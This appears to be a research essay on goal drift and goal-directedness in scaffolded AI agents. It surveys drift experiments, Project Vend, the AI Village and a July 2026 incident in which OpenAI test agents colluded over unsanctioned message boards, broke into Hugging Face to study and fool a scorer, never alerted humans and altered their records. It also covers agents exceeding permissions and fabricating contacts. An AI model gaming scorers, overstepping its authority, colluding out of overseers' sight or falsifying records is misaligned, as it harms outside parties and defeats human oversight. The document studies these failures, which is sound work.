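Both of these tests use short tasks with one fixed goal. On longer runs an agent can start with the right goal and end up with another, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the opposite goal, profit, though none told it to change its goal.

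The drift score compares a run without pressure to a run under pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks in the first and 60% in the second, its drift is 0.2. With a plain prompt, the four models drifted by 0.25 to 0.37 when their goal was low emissions and by 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

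The agents had more trouble in a second set-up, where they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tried to find what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own record, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically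 significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps under pressure alone. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure alone, continued the drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal if they could reason first, but they often failed to act on it fully. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a change of goal.

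The simulator view predicts roughly this, since a record of bad trading makes more bad trading the likely continuation. The reverse happened with the base models that Qin and colleagues tested, which fixed more bugs when their runs began with a stronger model's steps. The effect of a bad record varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent ordered a queue of patients, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's record. Some of the drift in the trading simulation came from an unclear prompt, and GPT-5-mini recovered perfectly only when the prompt specified that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

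In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly kept pursuing profit, following their own record instead of the scaffold's new goal.

Training can also pull an agent away from its assigned goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row inside the OpenCode scaffold, with a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in all ten runs. When the rule instead required the check and the comments gave reasons to favour speed, GPT-5 mini mostly obeyed.

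Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke either of these rules, but it did break one that required passwords in the source code and another that required handing over personal data without anonymising it. Unlike the other two models, Grok Code Fast 1 committed its clearest deliberate violations when comments persuaded it to pass on personal data that the rule told it to protect. The scaffold, the rules and the comments were the same for all three models, so the weights must account for most of the difference. An agent that refuses to put a password in the code is pursuing a goal that the scaffold did not give it, even if many users would be glad that it refused.

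### When a program keeps the goal

A builder who can't rely on the model to keep its goal can have a program keep it instead. Rodionov's small controller reminded a stopped agent of its goal, and several studies from 2026 take this approach further.

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a search agent that ran three more searches about the same film after finding the actress it needed to answer a question. They argue that a plan made at the start does not prevent this, because the agent can depart from it, and that a check at the end comes after the effort is wasted. So they added a second model that reads the goal and the record during the run. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to step in, and if it decides to, it reasons about the problem and writes a correction. The search agent's weights stay fixed.

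An untrained supervisor raised the average score on seven question-answering tests by only 1.84 points. After reinforcement learning taught it when and how to step in, the gain was 6.66 points, with about one correction per task. In a team of five specialised agents, the untrained supervisor made the results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. These gains aren't a clean measure of goal-directedness, because a second model may add ability as well as direction. Still, a builder can clearly add some direction without changing the weights of the agent that does the work. The scaffold was otherwise the same for both supervisors, so most of the gain came from changing the supervisor's weights.

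Arjmandi (2026) reports a more dramatic result in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*. In this design, ordinary code keeps the agent's plan, and the model can only propose changes to it. On one game from ARC-AGI-3, the agent never abandoned its plan when the code kept it, but removing only the plan store raised the abandonment score from 0.00 to the maximum of 1.00. However, the program scored the agent without the store against a reference plan that it had computed privately. The agent never saw that plan, so it is hardly surprising that it did not follow it. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so it also isn't clear that the plans were worth keeping.

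*Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) provides cleaner support for Claim B, though on a small scale. It is about simulated social occasions, such as a restaurant visit, in which a program keeps track of the expected course of events. None of the six runs with the full program had a major failure. All six did when the agents had only a short instruction about appropriate behaviour, as did all six in a version that gave them more facts about their surroundings. In the failed runs, the agents still talked fluently but skipped parts of the visit or didn't bring it to an end. A language model surely knows how a restaurant visit goes, so this looks like an ability that the agents had but did not use without the program. The program also contained the script by which the researchers judged the runs, which gave it a considerable advantage.

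Scaffolds can also make a system look better behaved by making it less effective. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions while pursuing the user's goal. An agent drafting a follow-up email, for example, might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. Each of the 648 tasks had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. The more capable models overstepped more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 57% of its runs, while Llama 4 Maverick finished only 27% and overstepped in 3%. When people checked 20 tasks, the permitted way worked in only 70% of them, so agents may sometimes have had little choice. But at least one model finished 86% of the analysed tasks without overstepping.

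Cao and colleagues then put four of the models into heavier scaffolds, one of which separated planning from execution. The agents mostly overstepped less, but the share of tasks they finished within bounds fell sharply. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to overstep, so the lower rate does not show better control. The bare agents also show that users do not always want more goal-directedness, since the mailbox search does help with the email.

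### Whose goal it is

The goal a system pursues may come from the prompt, the training, the record of the run or a supervising program. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to ask which of these the goal belongs to, and their answers imply different views of what a scaffold can add.

For Daniel Dennett, the question is about the whole system. Dennett's intentional stance means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines an intentional system as anything that people can predict this way, "whatever its innards". The philosopher Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that this is a practical test, which leaves open whether the thing really has beliefs. By this test, a scaffold can add agency just by making a system's behaviour easier to predict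 from a goal. The restaurant program did this, and so did Shen and colleagues' supervisor, to a smaller extent.

Dennett's test can also help show where a goal comes from, because one can compare how well different goals predict a system's behavior. Someone who expected GPT-5 mini to protect security rather than follow its efficiency rule would have been right by the ninth task. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold sometimes changes which goal predicts best. On Dennett's terms, then, a scaffolded system can be an agent even though much of what makes it predictable is in its weights.

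Later writers disagree about how much such predictions prove. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of describing a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the stance is only a practical strategy, which people readily adopt towards anything that talks, and that real intentionality needs separate evidence. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) explains Jerry Fodor's stronger view that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause behaviour. On this view, a loop could add agency only if some part of the system came to contain a goal that drives its actions. BabyAGI's objective is a doubtful case, since it appeared as text in every prompt but often had little influence on what the model did. The map inside GPT-OSS-20B is also doubtful, because the researchers could read it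 but could not easily steer the model by changing it.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a middle position, that a system is an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions to reach coherent goals in many environments. The agents in the drift experiments meet this standard only moderately well, since some recovered their goal in the emergency room but not on the trading floor.

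Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not "normal agents", because it is hard to say what the agent is. The model keeps nothing between calls, its output is partly random, small changes of wording can change its behaviour a lot, and it deals with the world only through text. A normal agent can be told apart from its surroundings, stays the same agent within and across runs, and doesn't contradict itself. Perrier and Bennett think that memory and tools do not fix this, and that a scaffold would add agency only if it made the system stable in these ways.

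The experiments support Perrier and Bennett on some points. Menon and colleagues could change a model's apparent goal by giving it another model's record, which is hard to do to a person. But an agent's stability depends a great deal on the model. GPT-5.1 usually returned to its assigned goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks across hundreds of runs. Post-training made Gemma 4 succeed on the same shopping tasks every time, which its base model never did. The instability therefore seems to depend partly on training and not to be inevitable in language-model agents. Perrier and Bennett's proposal to measure an agent's stability before, during and after deployment is sensible in any case.

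In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people make something an agent by treating it as one, above all by holding it accountable. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a model has more agency than its predecessor. They also suspect that companies benefit from such talk, because it can shift the blame for harm from a developer to a product. Their account places the source of all agency outside the model and the program, in society rather than in a scaffolding loop.

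Timaite and Castelle's claim is not about how hard a system tries, so no score on a block-building task could refute it. Their warning about blame is a good one, and the drift studies help make it concrete, since a developer chose the training that made a coding agent break its instructions. But the theory can't replace the measurements. The worry about planning systems is about behaviour, such as whether an agent will keep looking for a way around an obstacle at step 200, and that does not depend on whether anyone holds the agent accountable.

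The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes ordinary reproducers from scaffolded ones, such as viruses, which carry the information for making copies of themselves but need a cell's machinery to make them. By analogy, a scaffolded agent would be a goal that can be pursued only with outside machinery. In the trading simulation, the sentence about low emissions would be the virus, and the model and its loop together would be the cell. The user would then be adding a goal to a system that already had most of the capacity to pursue it.

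The comparison with a virus fits the way people use coding agents, which sit idle until somebody types a task. It fits the experiments less well, because the machinery didn't serve every goal equally. GPT-5 mini gave up rules that went against security much more readily than rules that protected it. The comparison can allow for this, since a virus can't use every kind of cell. It is less helpful for GPT-4o mini, which often kept pursuing the temporary goal after it was supposed to stop. By then nobody was giving it that goal, and what remained of the goal was the record of the agent's own trades.

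## Scaffolded agents observed at work

The drift experiments were small enough for researchers to change one thing and compare the results. Since 2025, companies and research groups have also let scaffolded agents run for weeks on open-ended jobs, sometimes handling real money and dealing with strangers. These runs show things that a 30-step test can't, such as what an agent does after two weeks of failure. They are weak evidence about causes, because the people running them seldom changed the model and the scaffold separately. But they usually do show whether the model, the scaffold or the people watching kept the agent working toward its goal.

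### A vending machine, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began with a simulation. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put a model in charge of an imaginary vending machine. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. A second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model they tested had some runs that went badly wrong.

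Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model assumed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It searched the web for an emergency contact, sent an email warning of "Critical Business Failure", and announced that it was closing the business. When fees kept coming out of its account, it sent another alarmed email. The closing notice was message 245 of 1,076, so a loop can run for over 800 messages after the model has given up its goal. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so forgetting is a poor explanation.

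In a newer simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), the agent runs a network of machines and pays for a site visit each time it restocks one. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program with fixed stock-control rules and no language model. Such a program cannot drift off task, but its programmers also knew what sort of problem it would face, so its advantage may come more from better arithmetic than from better persistence.

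In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tested an agent in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its goal was in the system prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. The agent owned a vending machine, had to make profits from it, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could keep notes, search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat service.

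Claudius lost money running its shop. According to Anthropic, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Its prompt told it throughout to make a profit, but customers who wanted other things also wrote to it all day. Anthropic still described the shop as "close to success". Noor Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, thought it showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Al-Sibai is right about that first month, since the agent had one stated goal and moved away from it.

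For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added a second agent to the scaffold, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve plans. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the shop became profitable. The headline suggests that the agents' conversations still strayed from business. The new scaffold seems to have helped keep the shop on its goal, but the newer model might have done as well without a chief executive.

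### Nine months in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI through demonstrations. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes its first nine months, in which 19 models worked on 16 goals. Each agent had its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the others. The agents worked two hours every weekday at first and later four, spending between 20 and 80 hours on each goal.

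The agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Later they sold $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment that lacked a control group, and one agent's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. People could write in the group chat during the first two projects and part of the merchandise sale, and they helped the agents a good deal. More capable agents later raised less money, which AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* explained by saying "It helps if your donors are human".

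The agents often abandoned their goals. OpenAI's o3 regularly left its goal to work on spreadsheets, and GPT-5 did the same for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for two weeks as if it were trapped, when it was only clicking in the wrong places, and published a plea for help. Newer models in a similar set-up did better. GPT-5.2 did not drift into spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks.

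The agents all had the same general scaffold, so this is better evidence about models than the office shop provides. It agrees with the laboratory tests of goal drift, in which the newer models were also steadier. But Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", because there is only one copy of each model, and that copy carries its own memory from week to week. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded many supposed software faults in its notes, which made it more likely to treat the next failed click as a fault too. A fresh copy might have behaved quite differently. If so, the trouble came partly from the scaffold's memory, which fed the model its own mistaken conclusions.

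False notes can mislead other agents as well. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents leaving messages and handoff notes for later versions of themselves, and warns that others can base decisions on a mistake once it is recorded.

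The staff did more than the scaffold to keep the agents working toward goals. They set a new goal every one to four weeks and stepped in when agents seemed to have given up. According to AI Digest, a staff member had to remind the agents on day 190 to focus on their own goals and stop waiting.

In December 2025 the staff let the agents choose what to work on. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that they began by writing elaborate documentation of supposed computer bugs, until a person pointed out that most of these were user error. They then built some useful tools. Meanwhile, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file, and eventually succeeded. So the agents kept working without an assigned goal, and one of them was very persistent. But the work they chose looks like a continuation of what was already in their notes, and they needed a person to tell them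 that the bug documentation was pointless.

### Research tasks finished unaided

Working agents inside companies get much narrower goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rise from 13% to 35%.

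Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Before an agent monitors a run, people have designed it, started it and usually decided what a problem would look like. Serving code leaves more for the agent to work out. This difference in human preparation could explain the gap, but serving code may also simply be harder to write.

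"Unaided" also covers only part of the job, because a researcher chose each task and described it to the agent, presumably with some idea of what agents can do. Even then, in October the agents needed help with or failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

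The doubling between March and October is weak evidence about Claim B, because the company changed its models and its scaffolds over those months, and its researchers probably learned to write better requests. That last problem affects METR's time horizons less, because METR chooses the tasks. In OpenAI's figures, a person sets the goal and the agent has to keep to it for a few hours, which it now does about half the time.

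### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent must use a specific flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

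Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

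Most of what the agents sought concerned the test itself. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, an unintended flaw that the benchmark's developers estimate affects 30% to 40% of the tasks. These agents looked for other ways to pass and soon had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. But they had wrongly concluded from the paper describing the test that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They therefore spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

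METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared systems | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
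| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or records for around 30%, though METR says the two are hard to tell apart. Early accounts were simpler. For example, Willison (2026) wrote in July that the model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR had more evidence, and its version is probably closer to the truth, but its staff did not have time to check the labels in detail.

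A few agents declined to take part or limited what they did. Many more wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." None of the agents whose records METR searched tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from their failure. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. By this point the group had at least two aims that no prompt contained: fooling the scorer and helping one another.

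In 2023, one of the agents that ARC Evals tested stopped looking for its login details after one guess. By contrast, the agents of July 2026 worked around obstacles for days, which is strong evidence for Claim A.

### Loop, training or incentives

The loop didn't supply these aims directly. Each agent's instructions allowed only the one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The scaffold did give the agents time, since many runs lasted for days, and a growing record full of messages from other agents, which may have acted as new instructions. After an agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. A predictor would do much the same, because joining is the likely next step in a record where everyone is joining an attack. The table is evidence against this as a full explanation,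 because only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment.

The test's incentives explain more. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to study the scorer, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But a score only matters to a model that something has made pursue scores, which suggests that training plays a part. According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post by the Village's staff, OpenAI considers reward hacking the main cause. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that its designers did not intend, and a model that has often gained from it in training may look for similar chances elsewhere.

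The timing supports this. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, two months earlier. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models in training had shared ways to hack and cheat when no security test could explain it. The agents' helpfulness may also come from training, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that they had some training in working together.

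The Village offers a rough comparison. Its staff have also given agents impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, and no agent went out of bounds to achieve one. The staff suggest this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success. That is plausible, but the two settings differ in many other ways. The Village has 27 agents, each running a different model, its security safeguards are always on, and agents can email the staff for help. The goal of reducing global poverty also has no scorer that an agent could fool.

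In the Village, GPT-5.6 Sol is currently the agent least inclined to take charge, and the GPT-5.6 agents have limited their own contact with outsiders more strictly than their prompts require. Copies of Sol also took part in the incident at OpenAI. The same model can evidently behave very differently in different surroundings, so its weights alone don't explain what happened. We can't tell from this comparison which feature of the surroundings mattered, because they all changed at once.

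The record fits an account in which training made the agents ready to chase a score, impossible tasks triggered this tendency, and long runs with a shared message board let it spread, but I can't say exactly how much each contributed.

METR could not test such an account. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and its staff could not run the research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. The obvious experiments would be to repeat the test with only solvable tasks, without the messages, or with versions of the model saved before particular stages of training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for something close to the last of these, to find out whether specific reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. Until somebody does this work, the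 incident provides little evidence about Claim B, and it provides none about Claim C, since both models had been through extensive post-training.

### Prompting, role-play and selective reporting

Some critics doubt that the agents had aims of their own in any interesting sense. One reason is that people set the whole thing up. OpenAI switched off safeguards, as Willison noted, and told its agents to break into software, so it is not surprising that they did. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, objected in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies seemed to be blaming the model.

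But the instructions limited each agent to one target, and the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside it. The incident would also be an odd publicity stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI's own policy requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Klingebiel is still right about responsibility. Agents had already misused the same internal system in June, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July after making what it thought were the necessary repairs.

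Role-play is a subtler explanation, which follows from janus's idea of a simulator. On this view the agents were continuing a familiar kind of story, in which machines discover one another and rebel. This fits some of the behaviour above well. Claudius in a blue blazer and Gemini's plea for help both read like scenes from fiction, and some Village agents in late 2025 wrote that they were living in a simulation. The July incident is a weaker fit, because few stories are about machines that want to know how a grading program works, and some of the agents described the breach as real. Even if the agents were playing a part, they played it for days against a real company's systems, so role-play bears more on where the aims came from than on whether the system acted on them.

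Selective reporting is a fair worry about most of these cases. A closed vending business makes a better story than a day of ordinary sales, and the Village's staff admit that they searched their own records for events that matched OpenAI's. Counting how often such events occur helps address this worry. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so.

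METR's records cover only the agents that used the message board, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands, so most agents in the test never joined the attack. Of the 533 that were already on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. The board strongly drew in the agents that used it, but most never did, perhaps because their tasks were solvable or because they didn't look.

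The investigators also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, which were far too long for people to read themselves. Sol was one of the models being investigated, and METR says it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. The agents themselves had made small alterations to about 7% of the records. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms of access, under which OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information. METR answers that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.
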